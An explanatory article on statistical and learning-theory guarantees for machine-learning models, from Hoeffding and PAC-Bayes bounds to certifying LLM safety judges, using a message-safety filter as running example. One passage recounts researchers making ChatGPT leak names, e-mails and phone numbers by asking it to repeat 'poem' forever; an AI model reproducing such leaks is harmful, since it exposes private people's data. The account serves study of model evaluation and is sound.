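# Mathematical guarantees for AI systems that learn and adapt

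## What does a guarantee about a learning system say?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from data. Engineers who want a program to sort messages or read medical scans choose a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out the rules. They then run an optimisation procedure, called training, which sets the parameters so that the program does well on a collection of examples. The resulting program is called a model. A guarantee about a model consists of a mathematical statement about its behaviour and the conditions under which that statement is true. The statement might be that the model will be wrong on at most a certain share of future cases, or that no small change to one particular input will alter its answer.

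For conventional software, a programmer can often prove such things from the text of the program. A sorting routine has a specification (return the same items, in order) and a few dozen lines of code that a person can check against it. A trained model, by contrast, may have billions of parameters that nobody chose individually, and the nearest thing to a specification is its set of training examples, which leaves out every case that has not come up yet. Many systems also change after release, as their makers retrain them on new data. Grindrod (2026), in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, counts this opacity among the defining weaknesses of current AI and expects mathematics to help "replace blind trust with warranted confidence". This raises the questions of what would count as a warrant and how much confidence a given warrant justifies.

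### A filter for unsafe messages

Suppose a messaging service wants to flag threats and instructions for making weapons. The company collects messages, pays people to label each one safe or unsafe, and trains a classifier, which is a model that assigns every input to one of a few classes. One existing product of this kind is Llama Guard, a language model used to classify text as safe or unsafe.

To measure how well the filter does, the company needs a loss, a number that records how bad a single answer was. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The company also needs a distribution, which describes the messages the filter will receive by giving the probability of each possible pair of message and correct label. Nobody knows this distribution, and the theory assumes only that it exists. The company has only a sample of n labelled messages.

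The risk of a model h, written R(h), is its average loss on new cases from the population it will be used on. With 0-1 loss, this is its true error rate. The empirical risk, R̂(h), is the model's average loss on the n cases actually observed. The empirical risk can be computed directly, but the risk can't, because it depends on the population's unknown distribution. Most of the theory concerns how to draw conclusions about the risk from the empirical risk.

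The empirical risk on the training messages is usually too low, because training adjusted the parameters to fit those messages. Practitioners therefore split the data, train the model on one part, and evaluate it on the other. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Cases that played no part in building the model are called held-out data, or a test set.

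A guarantee also requires an assumption that links the messages in the sample to the messages still to come. The usual one is that they are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every message comes from one fixed distribution and none carries information about any other. A weaker condition is exchangeability, which holds when any reordering of the list is exactly as probable as the original. Every i.i.d. list is exchangeable, but not every exchangeable list is i.i.d. *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency* (Campi, 2024) shows this with Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The sequence red, white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and so has every other order of three reds and a white. Yet the draws are not independent, because each red makes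 another red more likely.

The difference affects what we can learn from a sample. Campi's formula for the urn implies that after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally probable. Before drawing begins, each draw has an even chance of being red, but the share of reds in a very long run is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50%. If the draws were independent, the share would have to approach one half.

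### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) aims to separate good reasons for trusting software from bad ones. In its account, a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some contract and accept that they stand to lose if it does not. The contract is whatever the person relies on, such as accuracy or equal treatment of two groups. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Because trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the model, either can exist without the other.

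Under Jacovi and Miller's definition, trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a moderator at the messaging company trusts the filter because its dashboard looks good. Good-looking dashboards and good models do tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if a colleague secretly replaced the model with a worse one and kept the dashboard, the moderator would trust the filter just as much. The moderator's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent. To find how much of people's trust is warranted, an experimenter can damage or improve the model and measure how much their trust changes.

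Some writers call this "calibrated trust." The term is unfortunate because statisticians already use "calibration" to mean how closely a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right.

Jacovi and Miller observe that trusting a model because of its test record really means trusting the evaluation scheme. They say such a scheme assumes that the data represent their source, with correct labels and a suitable mix of cases, and that the source does not change much over time. It also assumes that the measure stands for the contract, so that a good score implies the capability and a bad score implies its absence. These assumptions are not yet mathematical, but a mathematical guarantee depends on all of them.

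### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has assumptions, evidence, a confidence level and a claim. For the message filter, the assumptions might be that the test messages and future messages are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and that nobody alters the filter. The evidence might be a test on 1,000 held-out messages, with 50 errors. The claim, at a 95% confidence level, is then that the true error rate is at most 8.9%, which the next few paragraphs derive. A computed statement of this kind about one particular system is called a certificate.

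Much of what companies publish about their systems makes a claim but omits the other parts of a guarantee. *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* (Szyller, 2026) opens with an invented but familiar example, "We aligned it. It won't leak", alongside OpenAI's claim to remove personal information from its training data. Researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it produced names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. Szyller classifies guarantees by their backing as empirical (somebody tested the claim), statistical (it holds with a certain probability) or formal (it provably holds). He places cryptography in the formal category, along with a system that never does anything.

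The confidence level is the part readers most often misread. It is the probability, over the draw of the test data, that the procedure yields a true statement. It is not the probability that the filter is right about a given message, nor, strictly speaking, a property of any single certificate. Campi stresses that a claim about the method, made before the data arrive, differs from a claim about the result, made afterwards. He borrows a comparison from his co-author Simone Garatti, in which a seller cares about the quality of the production line while a buyer cares about the single item being bought. If twenty companies each certify a filter at 95% confidence, one false certificate would not be surprising, and a reader could not identify it from what the certificate says.

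### Hoeffding's inequality

The basic result for held-out data goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1963. Fix a model h and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Then test h on n i.i.d. cases that played no part in choosing it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof bounds the chance that the certificate is wrong, which happens only if the average loss on the n test cases falls below the model's risk R by more than some margin ε. Multiplying the total shortfall by a positive constant λ, to be chosen later, and exponentiating the result turns the sum over cases into a product. Because the cases are independent, the average of this product is the product of the factors' averages, and because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each factor averages at most exp(λ²/8). Markov's inequality (a positive quantity seldom exceeds a large multiple of its average) then bounds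 the chance of a shortfall of ε by exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

With δ = 0.05, or 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. For 1,000 test messages the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so an observed error of 5% gives an upper bound of about 8.9% on the true error. With 10,000 messages the margin falls to 1.2 points and the bound to about 6.2%. Halving the margin takes four times the data, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% on 1,000 messages increases the bound only from 8.9% to 10.9%.

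Hoeffding's bound is also looser than necessary for a filter that is right most of the time. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, gives the typical scatter of a test error rate as √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the true error rate. With n = 1,000, that is 0.7 percentage points at θ = 5% and 1.6 at θ = 50%. Hoeffding's margin does not depend on the true error rate, so it must be wide enough for the worst case, a filter that is wrong half the time. With 0-1 loss, exact binomial probabilities give a tighter bound, which is the largest true error rate at which the test would still produce so few errors with probability at least δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this exact version as standard practice. The table compares the two bounds for a filter with 5% error on the test and δ = 0.05.

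| Test messages | Errors | Certified by Hoeffding | Certified by exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.4% | 5.1% |

Langford was arguing against the practice, still in use, of treating the error rate as a bell curve and reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. If a model makes no errors on the test, this method gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model is perfect, though a finite test can't show that.

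A certificate of this kind passes the intervention test for warranted trust. Suppose someone had damaged the filter before the test, raising its true error rate to 15%. By the same inequality, the chance of it making 50 errors or fewer on 1,000 messages would be at most exp(−20), about two in a billion. The damage would therefore almost certainly have changed the certificate, and with it the trust of anyone who relied on it.

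This guarantee depends on assumptions that can each fail in an ordinary week at the messaging company. One is that the model is fixed before anyone sees the test results. If the engineers try a hundred versions on the same 1,000 messages and keep the best, the formula no longer applies to the version they keep. Other bounds allow for choosing a model on the same data, but they are looser.

Independence is harder to check. Langford calls it the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and says that anyone applying the theory must judge it case by case. Suppose the 1,000 test messages are really 100 messages that spammers sent ten times each. The test then holds only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the correct Hoeffding figure is 17.2%, even though the spreadsheet still has 1,000 rows.

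The population a system encounters in use can also differ from the one its certificate covers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, certifies a safety judge's risk only on prompts and responses from one fixed generator. If a different language model replaces that generator, the certificate no longer covers the population the judge encounters.

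The usefulness of a guarantee also depends on the loss it bounds. If 3% of messages are unsafe, a filter that flags nothing has an error rate of 3%, and so gets a better certificate than the filter in the example. The theorem still holds, but the company's contract asked for few errors when the company wanted few missed threats.

### Four kinds of claim

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee about the average case. This suits the company's managers, who deal with millions of messages. It is less useful to a user whose message the filter has just blocked, because a filter with an average error rate of 5% could be nearly perfect on most messages and still get every message in one dialect wrong.

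That user needs a claim about a single answer. The filter may attach a probability to its verdict, such as "unsafe, 97%", and we can check whether such verdicts are right 97% of the time. Or it may return a set of candidate labels, with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the true one. Both claims still involve averaging over cases, so neither is strictly about a single answer.

A person who wants to get a threat past the filter takes a message it catches and changes letters until it goes through, rather than drawing messages at random. Against them, the company needs a claim about every input near a given one, such as that no change of up to two characters turns this verdict from unsafe to safe. Such a claim need not involve probability. A good average gives no assurance of this, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, the public research funder's record of a project on adaptive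 and robust AI at King's College London. The researchers report large classes of problems in which accuracy measures make it very difficult to tell a stable system from an unstable one, and in which the two can be arbitrarily close to each other.

A filter that keeps learning has no fixed h to test, so a guarantee has to cover a long run of use. For example, the guarantee might be that the filter's total loss over a year will not be much higher than that of the best single filter chosen in hindsight. Such a guarantee can hold without assuming that the data come from a probability distribution, but the filter may still perform badly in a particular week.

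According to the latest published description of the King's College project, whose funding ran to the end of 2025, the project produced new criteria for detecting instability and a framework for systems that learn from their errors. The description adds that "further work is needed to bridge the gap between current theoretical understanding and practice". UKRI's record links this gap to the difficulty of learning from few examples when each has very many features. On the practical side, the Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* recommends that any public-sector use of AI come with statistical evidence of its performance, including the distributional assumptions and the limitations, which is roughly the information missing from the guarantee.

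## Why should good results on past data carry over to new data?

Training chooses a model from an enormous number of candidates by how well they do on the examples, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the chosen model's results on the same examples.

Suppose the messaging company has 1,000 worthless filters, each made by tossing a coin for every possible message, so each has a true error rate of about 50%. The company tries them all on the same ten messages. Any given filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. If the company keeps that filter, its empirical risk is 0 but its risk is still about 50%. Hoeffding's proof requires the losses on different cases to be independent, and the chosen filter's losses are not, because the choice depended on all ten results.

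### Covering every candidate at once

The remedy is a bound that holds for all candidates at once, including whichever one the company picks. Suppose the hypothesis class H, the set of all models the procedure could have returned, has a finite number of members, |H|. For any one member h, the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. The chance that the margin ε fails for any member of H is therefore at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

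R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The margin grows at most logarithmically with the number of filters being compared. With 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, it was 3.9 percentage points for one filter. It is 6.2 points for the best of a hundred filters and 9.2 for the best of a million.

The list of candidates has to exist before the data arrive, but engineers usually look at one version's score before they build the next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) contrasts this interactive practice with a theory that deals with individual, fixed procedures. The union bound can still cover the practice if we count every version that the engineers might have built. A score on 1,000 messages has 1,001 possible values, so 99 scores could lead to as many as 1,001⁹⁹ different hundredth versions. The margin is then 59 points. The bound uses this worst-case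 count even though real engineers make far less use of the scores than it allows.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The same reasoning shows when learning is possible. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if some procedure can come close to its best member from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data. More exactly, for every tolerance ε ("approximately") and failure probability δ ("probably"), there must be a sample size n at which the procedure has at least a 1 − δ probability of returning a model whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class.

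For a finite class H, picking the model with the lowest empirical risk is enough to get close to the lowest risk in the class, given enough data. Suppose that every model's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk. The chosen model's risk is then at most ε/2 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best model, which is at most ε/2 above the best model's risk. The chosen model's risk is therefore at most ε above the best model's. By the union bound, (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples are enough for the supposition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million models and ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 14,000 examples.

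This argument assumes uniform convergence, which means that with a large enough sample, the empirical risks of all models in the class are close to their risks at the same time. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that uniform convergence concerns only the difference between the two risks. For example, a class of filters that look only at a message's length would be easy to learn, but even its best member would be useless.

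### Infinite classes

Most classes are infinite, so a bound that depends on ln|H| is no help. For example, the filters in a class might all use the same danger score and differ only in the threshold t above which they flag a message. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on any n messages they give at most n + 1 different patterns of verdicts, because moving t between two neighbouring scores doesn't change any verdict.

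Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory on counting such patterns. A class shatters a set of k cases if its members produce all 2ᵏ possible patterns of verdicts on them, and the VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can shatter one message but never two, since no threshold flags the lower-scoring message and passes the higher-scoring one. Straight lines that divide a plane into "safe" and "unsafe" have VC dimension 3, because they can separate the corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points. The number of parameters in a class is an unreliable guide to its VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

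A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns on n cases (for n ≥ d), which for large n is far below 2ⁿ. A standard form of the resulting bound uses S(2n), the largest number of patterns the class can produce on 2n cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 8 ln(4 S(2n)/δ) / n ).

For thresholds, S(2n) is 2n + 1. The margin is 31 points with 1,000 messages and 3.6 points with 100,000, so a guarantee this general needs many examples to give a small margin. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) quotes the general form, in which a margin of ε takes about C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for some universal constant C. Conversely, for two-class problems, if the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size gives uniform convergence for every distribution.

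Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs. Write "unsafe" as +1 and "safe" as −1, give each of the n inputs a random sign σᵢ by tossing a fair coin, and look for the model that agrees best with the coins. The complexity is the average, over all coin tosses, of the best agreement:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For thresholds on two messages with different scores, three of the four coin patterns match some threshold exactly, for an agreement of 1. In the fourth pattern, the lower-scoring message gets +1 and the higher gets −1, so every threshold gets at least one wrong and the best agreement is 0. Averaging over the four patterns gives a complexity of 3/4. A class with a single model has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern has complexity 1. With 0-1 loss, the bound is R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), again for all h at once with probability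 at least 1 − δ. If a class can fit pure noise, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### A bound of 1,490 percentage points

Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which pass an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. The weights are the network's parameters. Suppose a network has one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. It has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the added term in the finite-class bound is √(22.2 million / 100,000), or about 14.9.

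The true error rate is at most the training error plus 1,490 percentage points. This bound is true but vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100 percent. Reducing the added term to ten points would take about 1.1 billion examples.

One objection is that the count includes vast numbers of settings that training would never reach. If the networks that training does reach form a much smaller class, counting only those might make the bound useful.

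### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope with image classifiers. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". The labels now had no connection to the pictures, so no model could be expected to classify more than 10% of new pictures correctly. They then trained the same networks in the same way on the true labels and on the random ones. The accuracies below are for training without regularisers, which are techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, that discourage complicated models.

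| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Regularisers did not account for the good results on true labels, since randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer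 network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates. For CIFAR10 that is a little over 100,000 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

The small Inception network had the same hypothesis class, the same images and the same number of examples in the runs on true and random labels. A bound that depends only on these gives the same margin for both runs. That margin has to cover the 90-point gap on random labels, so it can't certify the 14-point gap on true labels. This argument applies to bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also applies to bounds based on an "effective" class of the networks that training can reach, because training on random labels reached networks that memorise noise.

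The experiment does not contradict any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a guarantee across all distributions requires a class of low capacity, but a model from a richer class may still do well on photographs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that there was much of a puzzle. He reproduces the behaviour on partly random labels with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. He also shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly and still give sensible curves for simple data, if higher powers are penalized more heavily.

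Wilson's formal reply changes the union bound by giving each model a weight P(h), chosen before seeing any data, and allowing it a failure probability of δP(h) instead of δ/|H|. The weights must sum to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for models with large weights. With equal weights the result reduces to the finite-class bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also notes. If the weights favour models with short descriptions, the bound is poor for a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels and better for a compressible one.

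Sterkenburg and colleagues distrust this kind of appeal to simplicity, because a change of coding scheme can make any chosen model's description short or long. Wilson's theorem still holds, since it allows any weights fixed in advance, but it doesn't explain why models with short descriptions in a given code would suit photographs. That depends on what photographs are like, which can't be derived from a union bound.

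### The case against uniform convergence

After Zhang's experiment, researchers tried to tighten the theory by measuring properties of the weights that training finds, such as how far they move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the resulting bounds can grow with more data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on handwritten digits from MNIST, updating the weights after every example. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while two leading bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times the data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. Updating on larger batches reduced the problem.

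They then proved that in some problems no refinement can help. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that carry its true class and D coordinates of random noise. One pass of gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights to improve the output on each example) yields a linear classifier, whose answer is the sign of a weighted sum. On any input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to this sum with the correct sign. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(m/D), where m is the number of training examples. With a thousand noise coordinates per training example, this is about 1, so the classifier is nearly always right.

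On a training input the noise contributes about 32, also in the right direction, because training has added that noise to the weights. If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the labels, the contribution becomes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier misclassifies every training input. Yet the reversed data set is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires one collection of data sets, with total probability at least 1 − δ, on which every model's empirical risk is close to its risk. For δ up to 1/4, any collection that probable contains some data set along with its reversal, so the gap between the two risks is nearly 1 for some model. This holds even if H contains only models that the algorithm produces and whose true error is tiny.

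In a further experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained an actual neural network, with 100,000 hidden units, to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new set, even though the set had the same distribution as the original.

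Their theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the empirical risk can be above or below the risk. A certificate needs a bound in only one direction, but they note that existing techniques are in effect two-sided. They also leave open the case of training with explicit regularisers.

Negrea and colleagues answered by applying uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. The gap for the trained model equals the gap for the stand-in plus the differences between the two models' risks and between their empirical risks. In a linear regression example, the stand-in is the model the same procedure would have found if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence holds for this stand-in, though not for the trained model, and the remaining terms can be calculated directly. This is a good defence of uniform convergence as an explanation, but it is less useful for producing certificates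 because nobody can remove the noise from a real data set's labels.

### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model depends on any one example, without using the hypothesis class. A training procedure has uniform stability γ if replacing any single example, in any training set, changes the resulting model's loss on any case by at most γ. Suppose the messaging company predicts tomorrow's share of unsafe messages by averaging the shares on n past days, and measures loss as the absolute error. Replacing one day's figure moves the average by at most 1/n, so γ is 1/n. A filter that memorises its training messages has γ = 1, because replacing a message can turn a right answer on it into a wrong one.

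Stability bounds the expected generalisation gap. If a training example and a fresh case come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves every expected value unchanged. The expected loss on the training example therefore equals the expected loss on the fresh case when the model is trained with that case in the example's place. So the expected gap is the expected difference in loss on the fresh case between models trained without and with it, which is at most γ by the definition of stability.

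γ is hard to find for a neural network. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer derived a formula for gradient descent in which γ shrinks as 1/n and grows with the total length of the training steps. The version with this simple form assumes a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Zhang and colleagues added the more basic objection that uniform stability is a property of the procedure over all possible data sets, so it too is the same for true labels and random ones.

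### Computing stability for the actual sample

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute stability around the specific data set being used. They use software from network verification, which usually proves facts about a trained network's outputs over a range of inputs, but they apply it to a range of weights. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight and widens them at each training step enough to allow for any k training examples being different. When training ends, the limits are guaranteed to contain the weights of every network that could have come from a data set with up to k replacements.

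Next, a separate validation case is passed through the network with all weights ranging over the box, which gives a lowest and a highest possible loss. The difference between them limits how much k replacements could change the loss on that case. Averaging these differences over the validation set, and adding a statistical margin for the set's finite size, gives a stability figure for the observed data and every dataset within k replacements of it.

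A figure for one data set does not yet bound an expectation over all of them, because the procedure might be stable here and unstable elsewhere. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker adapt a device from differential privacy, the theory of releasing statistics without exposing individuals. Let ε(S) be the stability at data set S, and let d(S, S*) be the number of examples in which S and S* differ. They define

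B(S) = max over S* of ε(S*) · exp(−β d(S, S*)),

so that unstable data sets count for less the further away they are. With n = 500 and β = 1/√n, a data set that differs in 100 examples counts for about 1% of its instability. By construction, changing one example changes ln B by at most β. A quantity with this property seldom strays far from its mean, and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

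expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp( β√( (n/2) ln(1/δ) ) + nβ²/8 ).

At β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every n, which is the penalty for generalising from one observed data set. In practice, the software computes one box for k = n, which limits the loss over every possible training set, and a few smaller boxes to tighten the result.

The networks are small. For MNIST, the task was to tell odd digits from even, and the network had 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 parameters. It was trained on 500 examples. The largest systems involved were language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, but they were kept fixed and used only to convert text into numbers. The bound covered a 16-unit classifier that took those numbers as input and was trained on 500 tweets to recognise hate speech. For 500 examples and 100 training steps, computing the bounds at 100 values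 of k took between 2 and 3.5 seconds. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker plot their bounds rather than tabulate them, and describe them as orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that are also provably valid. They measure cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes, so the results don't translate directly into error rates. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and training gets longer, because the box grows to include weights that no data set would produce.

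The theorem bounds the average gap over all training sets that might have come up, but the company wants to know about the one model it has. An appendix gives a bound for that model, but with 500 examples and 95% confidence it multiplies the width of the k = n box, measured in loss, by about 56. To keep this part of the bound below 0.1, the loss on every possible case would have to vary by less than 0.002 even if someone replaced the entire training set, and a procedure that insensitive would learn almost nothing from its data. It is easier to certify the finished classifier with the validation set. Hoeffding's inequality on 500 held-out tweets bounds its true error rate to within 5.5 points of the observed one, without using a box. Stability bounds are more useful to someone who has no examples to spare for a test, or who wants to compare training procedures rather than approve a single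 model.

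## Can a bound say anything useful about a very large model?

Wilson's weighted union bound replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight assigned to the model h before seeing any data. With equal weights, a network of a million parameters gets a useless margin of 1,490 percentage points. A useful bound for a large model needs weights that favour the models training is likely to produce. Most recent work sets the weights by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a model down.

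### The Occam bound

Suppose two people agree on a decoder, a program that turns strings of bits into models, before either of them sees the data. They also require that no valid string is the beginning of another, so that the end of a description is never in doubt. Now feed the decoder with coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular description of L(h) bits is 2^(−L(h)). The tosses can spell out at most one valid description, so these chances sum to at most 1, as the union bound requires of its weights. Setting P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) gives ln(1/P(h)) = L(h) ln 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h that the decoder can produce then satisfies

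R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This result is called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit. With the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs and 95% confidence, a margin of ten percentage points requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits. Storing a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, so the description must be more than 20,000 times shorter.

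The Occam bound also distinguishes the two kinds of network in Zhang's experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes encodes those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits for almost every random labelling. The bound's margin is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find it.

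### Distributions over models

PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester began in the late 1990s, extends the bound from single models to probability distributions over models. The prior, P, is a distribution that somebody fixes before seeing the data. The posterior, Q, is a distribution chosen afterwards by any method at all; despite the name, it need not come from Bayes' rule. To use Q, the company would draw a fresh filter from it for each message. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

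KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over models h drawn from Q.

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little weight. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form of the bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

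Here R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the risk and the empirical risk, averaged over models drawn from Q. The empirical risk is low if Q fits the data. The KL term is the penalty for that fit, and it replaces the description length. The last term accounts for the confidence level and a small technical correction, and it grows so slowly with n that it seldom matters.

The proof uses the quantity exp(2n(R(h) − R̂(h))²), which is large when a model's two risks are far apart. For any model fixed in advance, the average of this quantity over possible data sets is at most 2√n. The prior P doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit holds if we also average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the P-average on the actual data set is at most 2√n/δ. For any quantity, the Q-average is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of its exponential. The Q-average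 of 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))² is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound. Q may depend on the data in any way because the proof uses it only after the probabilistic steps are complete.

A distribution over models can have a smaller KL divergence from the prior than a single model does. Suppose the messaging company has 1,024 candidate filters with equal prior weight. Picking one gives a KL divergence of ln 1,024, or 10 bits. If 64 of the filters do equally well and the company draws at random among them, the divergence is ln(1,024/64), or 4 bits, because the company's choice is less specific.

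Neural networks can benefit from this, since small changes to their weights often make little difference to their answers. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replaced the fixed weights of networks with normal distributions and obtained non-vacuous bounds for the resulting randomised networks, which had many more parameters than training examples. If Q instead puts all its probability on one model, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger confidence term. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 with networks they had compressed. In 2024 they extended it to language models, with bounds on how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

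### An 80-bit change to a safety judge

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner, applies this theory to language models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The base models were Llama Guard 3, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion. A few hundred bits cannot describe eight billion parameters, but adapting an existing judge to a new safety policy requires only a small change. Lamb and colleagues therefore put the entire base model inside the decoder and count only the bits that describe the change. The theorem permits this as long as the base model does not depend on the n examples used to compute the certificate.

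The usual way to adapt a large model without training all its weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. Training adjusts only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is still far too many for a good certificate. A later method, TinyLoRA, builds the change by mixing fixed matrices, which the decoder can compute from the base model and a random seed, and trains only the amount of each. TinyLoRA can train as few as one number for the whole network, but the smallest version that Lamb and colleagues used trains one number for each layer.

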